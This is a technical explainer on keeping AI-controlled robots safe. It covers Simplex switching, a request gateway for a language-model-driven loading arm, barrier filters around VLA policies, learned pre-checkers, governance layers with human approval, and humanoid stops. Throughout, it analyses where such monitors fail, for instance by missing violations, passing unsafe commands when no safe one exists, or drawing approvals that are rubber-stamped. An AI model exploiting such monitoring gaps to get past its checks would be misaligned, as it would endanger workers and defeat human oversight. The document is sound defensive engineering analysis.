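*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which satisfy all the safety limits now, from *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

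Suppose the loading arm must not cross a plane in front of the rack. A decision module would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. Read the arm's position and speed from sensors that the complex controller can't influence.
2. Calculate where the arm would be one step later if it carried out the command.
3. If the arm could still stop before the plane from there, let the command through unchanged.
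4. Otherwise hand over to the simple controller, which in this case just brakes and cuts the power.

At a roughly steady speed, the command passes if

d ≥ v × t + v²/(2a) + v × Δt

where d is the distance to the plane, v the arm's speed towards it, t the response time, a the braking rate and Δt the time until the next check. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² and a check every 10 milliseconds, an arm moving at 2 m/s has to start stopping 0.62 m from the plane. At 1 m/s, 0.21 m is enough. Many industrial safety controllers skip the prediction. They compare the measured speed and position with fixed limits, and the integrator sets those limits far enough back to allow for stopping.

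The module also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the simple controller keeps control until a separate release condition is met, and *unlatched* if the complex controller resumes as soon as the danger has passed. The loading arm needs both kinds. Opening the gate causes a latched stop, which lasts until someone presses reset, while separation monitoring is unlatched, so the arm resumes when the worker walks away.

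A stationary arm is an easier case than an aircraft, since its simple controller only has to bring it to rest. This approach is attractive because the guarantee doesn't depend on the complex controller, so engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. The machine shop could install a new model every month without restarting a three-million-hour test. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a system should increase confidence in safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

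### How separate is separate enough?

Sha gives three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could happen.

Putting both controllers on one computer makes the first two conditions hard to meet. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either one also removes the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a variant called System-Level Simplex, which moves the safety controller and decision module to a dedicated chip.

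*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise for machines with little space. Neural networks and safety software run on one chip, but in two domains that a small supervising program keeps apart. The safe domain contains the monitor and controls the sensors and motors, so a network in the other domain can't reach the motors directly. The design worked on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. A machine shop has room in the control cabinet for separate hardware, which is easier to justify to an assessor.

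Sharing information can also defeat the separation. If the safety controller received the worker's position from the language model's camera software, any error in that position would carry over to the controller, even if it applied the correct rule.

### Building the loading arm

The safety controller is closest to the motors. The mode selector, emergency stops, enabling device and gate switch connect directly to it, and the ceiling sensor does too if the shop has removed the fence panel beside the rack. The controller reads the arm's speed and position from the joint sensors, compares them with its speed and space limits, and can cut the motor power on its own.

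A mode manager implements the table of states for the loading arm. It contains the start/restart interlock, which is a safety function, so it runs on the safety controller.

The robot's ordinary controller runs the six skills. A request gateway, a small conventional program, decides whether to pass each of the model's requests to the controller. The design resembles that of an agent that diagnoses overheating batteries in service vehicles, described in Nowaczyk (2025), *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*. The model in that agent also only proposes actions. A gateway checks each action's format and preconditions and simulates it before it is carried out, and each tool has only the permissions it needs.

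For the loading arm, a request could have five fields: the skill, the rack slot, the type of blank, a request number and a restart number. The request number prevents the arm from loading twice if the network delivers a message twice. The restart number goes up whenever the interlock trips, so the gateway can reject any request the model made before the worker went in. The request has no field for speed, path or free text. With six skills, 24 slots and five types of blank, the first three fields have at most 720 combinations, and an integrator can try them all.

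The model should also be able to output "unknown". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that learned components report uncertainty, the source of an observation and how long it remains valid, so that other software doesn't treat a guess as a fact. If the model can't determine whether slot 7 holds steel or aluminium, the gateway can ask the worker.

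When the gateway refuses a request, it should record the first check the request failed, as the evaluator in *ADMITBench* (2026) does for actions that language models propose in industrial plants. *ADMITBench* warns that separating the proposal from the check doesn't by itself provide the formal guarantees of Simplex, which also applies here. The gateway is conventional software without a performance level, so if someone could get hurt because it let a request through, the check on that request has to move to the safety controller.

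The next table matches the requirements to the parts of the cell. Clause numbers refer to Part 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Requirement | Clause | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| One selected mode, set by a person | 5.2.7 | Key-operated selector and mode manager |
| Deliberate start of automatic operation | 5.2.9 | Start button outside the fence and mode manager |
| Emergency stop | 5.4.2 | Stop buttons, safety controller and the contactors that cut the power |
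| Protective stop | 5.4.3 | Gate switch or ceiling sensor, safety controller and contactors |
| Normal stop | 5.4.4 | Stop button; the robot controller brakes, then the safety controller cuts the power |
| Single point of control | 5.5.1 | Mode manager, which accepts motion commands from the pendant or the gateway but never both |
| Start/restart interlock and reset | 5.5.2 | Reset button outside the fence and mode manager |
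| Speed monitoring | 5.5.3 | Joint sensors and safety controller |
| Enabling function | 5.5.4 | Three-position switch on the pendant and safety controller |
| Limits on where the arm can go | 5.7 | Mechanical stops, or space limits in the safety controller |
| Distance from people in a shared space | 5.10.3; Part 2, 5.14.5 | Ceiling sensor and safety controller |
| Verifiable safety settings | 5.3.5 | Locked configuration with a checksum |
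| Cybersecurity | 5.1.16 | Separate network, with the gateway as the model's only connection |
| Assessment of tasks, tools and workpieces | Part 2 | The integrator's work; no component can do it |

The model meets none of these requirements, so its errors can't undo the first thirteen rows. The last row is where separation stops helping.

### What the model must never be able to change

The model must have no way to write to any of the following:

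- the operating mode, or the signal that reports it;
- reset, start and restart, including any automatic "retry" that clears a stop;
- speed limits, space limits, protective fields and the settings that suspend a sensor;
- the tool centre point and the payload;
- the list of skills, the skills themselves and the gateway's rules.

The fourth item is easy to miss because the tool centre point and payload settings look like ordinary programming data, but ISO gives each its own clause in Part 1. If someone sets the tool centre point 30 cm short of the real tip, speed monitoring may check the wrong point, and the tip can exceed the speed limit whenever the wrist turns. A payload set too low can make the arm take longer to stop than the controller calculates.

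A model can affect these settings even without write access to them. Suppose the "load blank" skill sets the payload according to the type of blank in the request. If the model mistakes steel for aluminium, its request is still valid, but the skill sets the wrong payload. The integrator can avoid this by basing the safety limits on the heaviest blank, or by having the robot weigh what it picks up.

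A robot can also get round a safeguard physically. An arm that can put objects anywhere could place a crate in front of a scanner or hold a long bar out through the open side of the cell. The six fixed skills rule this out because engineers have seen where each one puts things. A model that generates its own motions would need space limits that include whatever the arm is carrying.

### What the safety controller can't detect

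**Hazards that depend on what the robot is holding.** A safety controller can measure that the gripper is moving at 200 mm/s, half a metre from the worker. It can't normally detect whether the gripper holds a foam pad, a scraper or an open can of hot coolant. Stopping can itself create a hazard. If the arm brakes at 5 m/s², the surface of the coolant tilts by about 27 degrees, and a nearly full can spills. Such a stop lacks what Hobbs and colleagues call *innocuity*, the property that an intervention doesn't cause harm of its own. The scope of Part 1 also excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids, so an arm's compliance with Part 1 doesn't show that it can carry them safely.

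Loading the wrong part can also be dangerous. If the model loads steel while the milling machine is running a program for aluminium, the cutter may break even though the arm has stayed within every limit. The worker then depends on the milling machine's door for protection. A barcode reader on the rack would catch many such errors without relying on the model.

A robot application includes its intended use, according to Machine Design. If the model adds a scraper or a new kind of job, the integrator has not assessed the resulting application, even though all the safety functions may still work.

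The more cautious the switch, the less the complex controller can do. Simplex lets the complex controller operate only where engineers have certified that the simple one can recover, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a paper on mobile robots. If engineers can certify only a small region, the robot stops in many places that are safe.

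People don't put up with unnecessary interventions for long. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter jets that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Its designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up.

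Unlike the pilots, a worker at the rack has no official off switch, but can defeat the gate switch by taping a spare magnet over it. A language model makes this more tempting if it keeps choosing tasks beside the rack while the worker is refilling it. The sensor is right to stop the arm each time, but by the thirtieth stop the worker sees the sensor as the problem. The integrator can tell the model where people are so that it picks tasks elsewhere, as long as the sensor still stops the arm when the model ignores that information. The shop should also count the stops and treat a rise as a fault in the application.

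**Mode confusion.** An arm may be motionless because it is locked, because it is waiting for the model, or because the gateway has refused a request. If the tablet shows the model's message "Loading slot 7 now" while the arm is locked, a worker may think the arm has crashed and go in to look, or learn to ignore the display. The status light should take its signal from the safety controller, and the tablet should show the gateway's reason for any refusal. The F-16 system similarly notifies the pilot when an automatic manoeuvre begins and ends.

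### A proposal with three layers

Some researchers want to add checks above the safety controller to deal with meaning. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can be enough, because the information needed to judge a plan arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a care robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

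| Layer | When it checks | What it asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot looks at its surroundings | Does the plan match the instruction and the rules? | Rejects a plan that leaves out the water |
| Operational | Once sensors have shown the situation | Is the robot certified to act under these conditions? | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
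| Functional | Continuously during movement | Is the motion itself safe? | Holds the robot when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer relies on what the layer above it guarantees. The operational layer can assume that the plan is authorised, and the functional layer can assume that the robot is in conditions that engineers designed its limits for. If a lower layer can't continue, it reports upwards and the model makes a new plan. In the machine shop, the user layer could reject "clear the chips" from someone without permission, and the operational layer could block the scraper while anyone is at the rack. The safety controller would be part of the functional layer.

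The guarantees are probabilities. By the chain rule, the probability that all three layers hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

However the layers' failures are related, the probability that all three layers hold is at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2. If each layer holds for 99.9 per cent of plans, that minimum is 99.7 per cent, so a model that makes 960 decisions in a shift could have almost three failures in that time. Most would be harmless, such as a blank loaded without permission. But the layers don't back each other up, because each covers a different kind of failure, so a strong one can't make up for a weak one. The safety hardware would still have to provide PL d.

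Another of the paper's formulas overstates the probability of safety when all three layers can fail together, which is the case that matters most. It adds the probabilities of each pair of layers failing together to this lower bound. Suppose all three layers use the same language model, whose errors make them all fail in 1 per cent of plans, and they never fail otherwise. The true probability of safety is 99 per cent, but the formula gives 0.97 + 0.03, or 100 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues do recognise that a shared model can cause joint failures, and suggest basing the functional layer on a separate model of the robot's physics.

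The proposal is a sketch that uses illustrative numbers instead of experiments. It acknowledges that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control, and that a new language model requires estimating the probabilities again. It also overstates the need for three run-time layers. With six skills and five types of blank, an integrator can answer most of the user and operational questions before the cell starts up. The extra layers are worth adding when the list of tasks is open-ended.

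### Turning written rules into checks

A language model can also help to build the safety system and then take no part in running it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, told a model to act as a senior functional safety expert, interpret ISO 13849-1 and extract the quantities needed for a formal rule. Engineers are supposed to verify the result. While the robot works, conventional code applies the rule

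d ≥ v<sub>max</sub> × T<sub>stop</sub> + 1.5 × d<sub>brake</sub>

where d is the distance between person and robot, v<sub>max</sub> their highest relative speed, T<sub>stop</sub> the delay from camera to decision, and d<sub>brake</sub> the robot's braking distance. Two identical computer boards each run a neural network that finds people in camera images. They monitor each other's voltage and exchange regular "heartbeat" signals, and a person in the stop zone triggers a category 1 stop.

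The rule doesn't count the distance a worker walks while the arm is braking. Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that approaches at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to brake. With the longest delay that Huang and colleagues measured, their rule requires a distance of 0.37 m. The formula in ISO 10218-2, with the same delay and the allowances used earlier for reach and measurement error, requires 0.98 m. The worker's movement during braking accounts for 0.48 m of the difference. Under the new rule, the worker and the arm would collide before the arm had stopped. An expert should catch the error, because ISO 13849-1 deals with the reliability of control systems rather than separation distances. But a busy expert might approve the formula because it looks plausible and includes a safety factor of 1.5.

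The hardware did better. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. That is quick enough for a compact cell, though at this pace 10,000 cycles take only about six minutes, and the longest delay in six minutes isn't a proven maximum. The team also caused faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
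| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat lost | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The system waits two seconds before it reports a sensor fault, to avoid false alarms. A worker can walk 3.2 m in that time, so protection during the delay depends on the other board and its camera. During a 40-second restart, there is no backup board.

Using two boards protects against one board failing, but not against both networks making the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also points out this weakness of redundancy. Huang and colleagues don't report how often their network misses a person, and nobody can calculate a performance level for the complete function without that figure. They describe the work as a path towards category 3 and PL d "rather than claiming full certification".

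They also tried to detect some of the hazards that depend on meaning, using a workstation instead of the two boards. They measured performance by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detection of abnormal behaviour, such as a fall, averaged 0.75 over three data sets. Detection of objects that don't belong in the workspace averaged 0.68, and on one data set it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. For now, locking the scraper in a cupboard is a more reliable way to keep it out of the gripper.

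## How well do software monitors and filters around AI controllers work in tests?

Software placed between an AI model and a robot's motors prevents many bad movements in tests, but it misses far more than a safety function is allowed to. Researchers have tested filters that adjust each movement, learned models that check a movement before it runs, and rule-based layers that decide which tasks may start. Only the filters come with a proof that the arm stays far enough from a person, and the proof holds only if the software knows where the person is and how hard the arm can brake.

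If the machine shop replaces its six fixed skills with a VLA, the request gateway has nothing to check, because the model outputs movements instead of skill names. The safety controller can still stop the arm, but the shop would like to need it less often, and it won't prevent the arm from knocking over a can of coolant.

### How a control barrier function limits a command

A control barrier function expresses safety as a number, h, which is positive while the robot is within a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an arm near a person, the simplest choice is h = d − C, where d is the distance between them and C is the smallest distance allowed. The barrier condition is

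dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the arm gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not approach at all. If the arm starts with a positive h and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

The filter doesn't plan anything. Many times a second, it takes the model's command, u<sub>model</sub>, and solves a small optimisation problem:

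minimise ‖u − u<sub>model</sub>‖² subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

The solution, u, is the permitted command closest to the one the model gave.

Suppose the arm moves in a straight line towards the worker at speed v, and the worker walks towards the arm at speed w. Then h falls at a rate of v + w, and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − C) − w. With γ = 2 per second and C = 0.25 m, the fastest permitted approach is:

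| Distance | Worker standing still | Worker approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 1.0 m/s | Arm must retreat at 0.6 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0 m/s | Arm must retreat at 1.6 m/s |

If the model commands 1.5 m/s when the worker is standing 0.75 m away, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. A command of 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. This example assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly, which a real arm can't do.

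### A barrier for speed and separation monitoring

Parma and colleagues account for braking by defining d as the smallest distance that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, rather than the current distance. The calculation assumes that the arm continues at its present speed for the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate, while the person keeps speeding up or slowing down at the rate just measured. The filter repeats this calculation 500 times a second for pairs of points on the arm and the person.

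They tested the filter on a UR10e, a six-axis arm, which hung from the ceiling and did a pick-and-place task. A stereo camera located 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor also measured the person's position. One version of the filter could swerve freely around the person. The other could also slow down along the planned path, and its calculation penalised leaving it. For comparison, a third controller used the conventional speed limit for separation monitoring, which assumes a constant walking speed. In simulation, all three ran for 15,000 seconds with the same recording of a person's movements.

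| | Conventional speed limit | Barrier, free to swerve | Barrier, stays near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Average time per lap | 6 minutes | 15 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Planned points reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Average distance from the path | None | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |

The version that stayed near the path completed 19 times as many laps as the conventional controller. On the real arm, it averaged 1.1 cm from the path, compared with 2.3 cm for the version that swerved freely.

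Swerving helps, but it also creates a problem under ISO 10218 because it takes the arm along paths that no engineer has watched. The version free to swerve sometimes moved into the operator's workspace. The other version limits how far each joint may deviate, but the published limit is 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints and higher for the others. Unless that is a misprint, the arm stayed close to its path mainly because of the penalty, which discourages large deviations but does not rule them out.

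The real arm also broke the barrier condition. With live tracking of a person, h sometimes became negative, and in some of those intervals the arm was still moving towards the person although the predicted separation was too small. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's movement changed faster than the arm could reverse. They suggest increasing C, which would also slow the arm down.

The optimisation also has to finish within 2 milliseconds. It failed to do so in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When it misses the limit, the controller repeats its previous command. One repeated command matters little, but a certified version would need a limit on how many repeats can occur in a row. When the software finds that no safe command exists, it brakes as hard as it can.

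This study did not test an AI model. The mathematics doesn't depend on where the original command comes from, but a VLA, unlike a conventional path, takes in the changed scene when the robot is pushed aside and may respond to it in unexpected ways.

### A barrier filter around a VLA

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, put a barrier filter around π0.5, one of the VLAs that Suh and colleagues tested with faulty cameras. At the start of each run, a vision-language model names an object for the arm to avoid. A detector finds the object in the camera images, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. Five other ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter is meant to keep these away from the object's ellipsoid. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds per command on a laptop processor.

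The simulation covered six conditions, with the object standing still or moving in different ways. A run counted as a disturbance if the object shifted more than 1 mm from where it should have been.

| Share of simulated runs | VLA alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed the object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Arm touched the object | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Completed the task | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Completed the task without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |

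On a small physical robot arm, the filter reduced runs with contact from 11 in 16 to 3 in 16. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

Better cameras would remove only some of the remaining failures. In the condition where the object moved farthest, the arm disturbed it in 22.4 per cent of runs with the filter, and in 18.4 per cent when the software received the object's exact shape and motion. The filter predicts how the wrist and forearm will move, but the simulated arm doesn't always move that way, and the filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm. If no command satisfies every constraint, the filter sends the VLA's original command to the arm, whereas a protective stop would halt it. An integrator would have to replace this fallback before using the filter near people.

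The objects in the simulation moved at only 50 mm/s. The software updates their positions every quarter of a second, and in that time an object at this speed travels just over a centimetre, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s travels 40 cm. The filter's results with slow objects are therefore weak evidence of how well it would protect a worker.

In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded something else. Any filter whose rules depend on what an object is can fail this way, even when its calculations are correct. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that researchers already use barrier functions for semantic rules of this kind.

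### Checking a movement before it runs

A barrier filter needs a formula for what to avoid, and nobody has an exact one for a bad grasp. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to recognise bad movements. It receives the instruction, the camera images, the state of the arm and the next five actions the VLA proposes. It then separately estimates the probability that the movement is acceptable and how much it would help the task. If the probability is too low, the VLA proposes another movement, up to a limit of five.

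Sun and colleagues took their training examples from reinforcement learning in simulation and labelled them automatically. During this learning, a network called a critic learns to estimate how well a run is likely to go from a given point. A movement scored badly if the critic's estimate fell after it, and it received an extra penalty if the run failed soon afterwards, for example because the arm dropped an object. Movements below a chosen score counted as invalid, which here means likely to spoil the task, not necessarily dangerous to a person.

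On about 100,000 test examples, the checker passed 2.0 per cent of invalid movements and rejected 4.9 per cent of valid ones. The share of rejections that are false alarms depends on how often the VLA makes mistakes. In the original data, about 5 per cent of movements were invalid. At that rate, roughly half of the movements the checker rejects would be valid.

Over 10,000 simulated runs in each of four groups of tasks, the checker raised average success from 30.8 to 37.6 per cent. Choosing at random among several proposals brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the checker's selection and not just from generating more proposals. On six tasks that the VLA already did well, success rose from 86.5 to 90.7 per cent.

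Each check takes 184 milliseconds on average. The check and the extra proposals together raise the time per decision from about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and a worker can walk 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds. By the time the arm moves, the image used for the decision may no longer show where the worker is. The checker is therefore much better suited to catching a crooked grasp than to detecting an approaching person.

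A controller that makes one decision every 1.1 seconds makes about 26,000 in an eight-hour shift. If 5 per cent of its proposed movements were invalid, the checker would miss about 26 of the roughly 1,300 invalid ones. Most of those would, at worst, make the robot drop a blank. But the system would meet PL d only if fewer than about one in three million of the missed movements were dangerous, and the tests don't measure that share.

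Two design choices also make Pre-VLA unsuitable as a safety function. It switches its checker off for the first 20 steps of each run so that it doesn't block preparatory movements. If all five proposals fail the check, the arm carries out the one with the best score. That keeps the task going, but a safety function has to lead to a safe state, which here means stopping.

### A governance layer with rules and human approval

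Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, check tasks instead of individual movements. Their runtime governance layer resembles the loading arm's request gateway, with monitoring and recovery added. It works in five steps:

1. The AI agent requests a skill. Each skill has a record of its preconditions, required permissions, level of risk and whether the robot can undo it.
2. Admission rules check that the skill is registered and permitted in the current environment.
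3. Policy rules allow the request, modify it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For example, they may allow a grasp near people but reduce its force and speed.
4. While the skill runs, a monitor looks for violations such as excessive force, too many retries or a person coming close.
5. After a violation or failure, a recovery manager can try again, return the robot to an earlier safe state, stop it or ask a person to take over.

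Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with an arm on a mobile base. Half contained an unauthorised request, and the rest contained a problem during execution. Separate trials tested recovery.

| Measure | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 0% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which unsafe execution continued | 100% | 22.2% |
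| Successful recovery from failures | 33.4% | 90.7% |

The interception rate shows that the rules work on clear cases. Simple fixed rules intercepted only 59.5 per cent of violations because they missed those that depend on context, such as entering a forbidden zone. The layer refused no legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some false refusals in practice.

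The detection rate is less informative, because it follows from probabilities the researchers chose. Their simulated monitor detects each violation with a fixed probability of 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on the environment. These average 60 per cent, so a detection rate of 61.3 per cent is expected. When they set the probability to 100 per cent everywhere, detection rose to 96.4 per cent. The experiment can show whether the layer responds correctly once it detects a violation, but not how often a monitor with real sensors would detect one.

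The monitor detected people coming too close in only 24.8 per cent of cases. It looks for people only when the environment is set to "human-shared". Qin and colleagues call this a matter of calibration, but in a factory, a person in a space that should be empty is the danger that a gate switch guards against.

The layer's human override has five modes. A person can approve every action in advance, approve only the risky ones, interrupt the robot at any time, take direct control, or review the record afterwards. The experiment tested only approval. The layer blocked every medium- or high-risk request that lacked approval when the override was active, and let all of them through when it was not.

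However, no people took part, and the software generated approvals at random. The test therefore shows that the layer follows an approval signal, not that a person would give good approvals. A worker who has approved 30 harmless requests in a morning may well approve the next without reading it. Qin and colleagues also did not test interrupting a moving robot, the part closest to what ISO 10218 requires. They leave a study with people and tests on a real robot for later.

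### Can the detection rate count as diagnostic coverage?

ISO 13849-1 counts diagnostic coverage below 60 per cent as none, so a detection rate of 61.3 per cent may look like a narrow pass. But the two percentages measure different things. Diagnostic coverage, as IFA explains it, concerns faults in the safety system itself, such as a relay whose contacts have welded together. ISO (2023) keeps a clause on diagnostic coverage in the current edition. Qin and colleagues instead count violations by the robot. The equivalent in the machine shop would be the share of approaching people that the ceiling sensor detects. If the sensor misses someone, the safety function itself has failed, and that failure counts towards its PFHd:

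dangerous failures per hour = dangerous situations per hour × share missed

The layer misses 38.7 per cent of violations. For it to stay below the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, dangerous violations could occur at most once in 387,000 hours, or 44 years. With a miss rate of 2 per cent, like Pre-VLA's, they could occur once every 2.3 years. These calculations give only a rough idea of the gap, because they assume the test results apply to dangerous situations in a real factory, which nobody has shown.

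The comparison with diagnostic coverage therefore shows only that machine designers give little credit to a self-test that finds six faults in ten, even when it only supports another protective measure. It does not mean that the governance layer has a diagnostic coverage of 61.3 per cent, or that it would reach the "high" class if it detected 99 per cent of violations. To find its real coverage, engineers would have to list the dangerous faults in its computer and sensors and work out how many its self-tests detect.

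### What the proofs assume

Some monitoring methods have a guarantee that covers only false alarms. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describe learned detectors that monitor a VLA while it works and predict failure. Both use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to set the alarm threshold from a sample of successful runs. If developers choose a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, no more than about one in 20 new successful runs should trigger an alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

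| Method | What the proof covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier for separation monitoring (Parma and colleagues) | The arm keeps the minimum distance | Accurate position and movement of the person, known reaction time and braking, a safe command always available |
| Barrier around a VLA (Agarwal) | The modelled parts of the arm stay clear of the object | Object at rest, exact shapes and positions, continuous control, a safe command always available |
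| Failure detectors (*SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*) | False alarms stay below a chosen rate | New runs resemble the successful runs used to set the threshold |
| Governance layer (Qin and colleagues) | Every request passes through both sets of rules | No other route to the robot |
| Pre-VLA (Sun and colleagues) | Nothing; its error rates are measurements | None |

Engineers can check some of these assumptions. In the machine shop, they can trace the wiring and network to confirm that commands have no other route to the robot. The rules could still be wrong, and in the simulation 17 of 507 unauthorised requests passed both checks. It is also reasonable to assume that the robot's braking performance is known, because manufacturers already have to measure or limit it.

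The person's position is harder to validate. In the study by Parma and colleagues, the 0.25 m allowance has to cover errors in the camera's measurements, sudden changes in how the person moves, the hand (since the 18 tracked points end at the wrist), and anything the hand is holding. They report no performance level for the tracking. At times h became negative, which shows that the allowance wasn't always enough.

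Safety-rated sensors could supply better evidence, and Parma and colleagues point out that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people in real time. The filter's guarantee would still be only as reliable as the sensor, and an assessor would also have to examine the optimisation software. Agarwal rightly treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result instead of a guarantee, because there is a gap between the proof and the working system.

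### What these layers can add

Proponents usually argue that such software supplements certified safety functions and catches errors they can't detect. Agarwal gives the example of an arm that knocks over a glass with its forearm while reaching for a dish, which neither a speed limit nor a gate switch would prevent. Qin and colleagues say that very fast reactions belong in the robot's controller or in hardware interlocks, while their own layer handles permissions, recovery and records. They acknowledge that their layer doesn't suit a VLA that produces continuous movements without separate skills.

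This defence is convincing as long as nobody's safety depends on the extra layer. The machine shop could set a barrier filter to slow the arm slightly before the safety sensor would stop it. The worker at the rack would then cause fewer stops, and the sensor would still stop the arm if the filter failed. The shop could also use a checker like Pre-VLA to reject poor grasps. But it couldn't shorten the protective distance on the grounds that the filter usually works.

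That restriction reduces the filter's speed advantage. With the barrier filter, the arm completed 19 times as many laps because the filter replaced the conventional speed limit. If a certified sensor still enforced that limit, the filter could save time only by steering the arm away from people, and much of the improvement might disappear. To keep the full improvement, the shop would need a safety function that itself measures how the person is moving, with a performance level for the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes.

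## What happens when stopping itself depends on a learned controller?

A fixed robot arm stays in place when its power goes off because brakes clamp its joints, but a walking humanoid falls over. To stop safely, the humanoid has to keep balancing, usually with a controller trained in simulation. Nobody has yet shown that such a stop is reliable enough to meet a performance level.

### Why cutting the power isn't enough

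Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine without power is harmless. But a legged robot such as a humanoid can stand still only while its motors, sensors and balance software all work. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the stop. If the centre of mass of a 68 kg robot drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 330 joules. A robot arm with an effective mass of 15 kg, moving at 1 m/s, has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy.

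Stopping faster doesn't always help either. A humanoid with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step has to put its foot down in the right place first, because it would probably tip over if it froze. The stopping time therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride, and the integrator has to plan for the point where stopping takes longest.

The stop categories don't fit humanoid robots well. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a humanoid's controlled halt to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off. If the robot keeps balancing under power, the halt looks more like category 2, which IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow for an emergency stop.

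### A humanoid in a Siemens test cell

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues reported on a small humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, that carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor blocked most of the perimeter, and a light curtain monitored the open side. If a person or the robot broke the curtain's beams, or someone pressed the emergency stop, a safety PLC sent a wireless stop command using PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost, late and corrupted messages.

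A program on the robot's computer received the command and signaled the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. The motors stayed powered. The robot could move again only after a person reset the system.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects someone | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
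| Command crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measured; limit configured |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the time the robot itself takes to stop. This total uses the measured delay of the wireless link. It rises to about 1.27 seconds if the delay is instead the full 192 ms that the link's watchdog timer allows before it triggers a stop.

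The researchers also interrupted communication in four ways: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected the wired part of the network and stopped the safety PLC. They tried each method three times, and in all 12 trials the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. By contrast, Agility Robotics reports in *Built for the Real World* that an earlier version of its humanoid robot, Digit, fell if it had communication problems with its external safety controller.

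Twelve trials are too few to rule out frequent falls. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would have a 7 per cent chance of passing all 12. The trials also broke the link to a robot whose balance controller still worked, so they don't show what happens when that controller fails.

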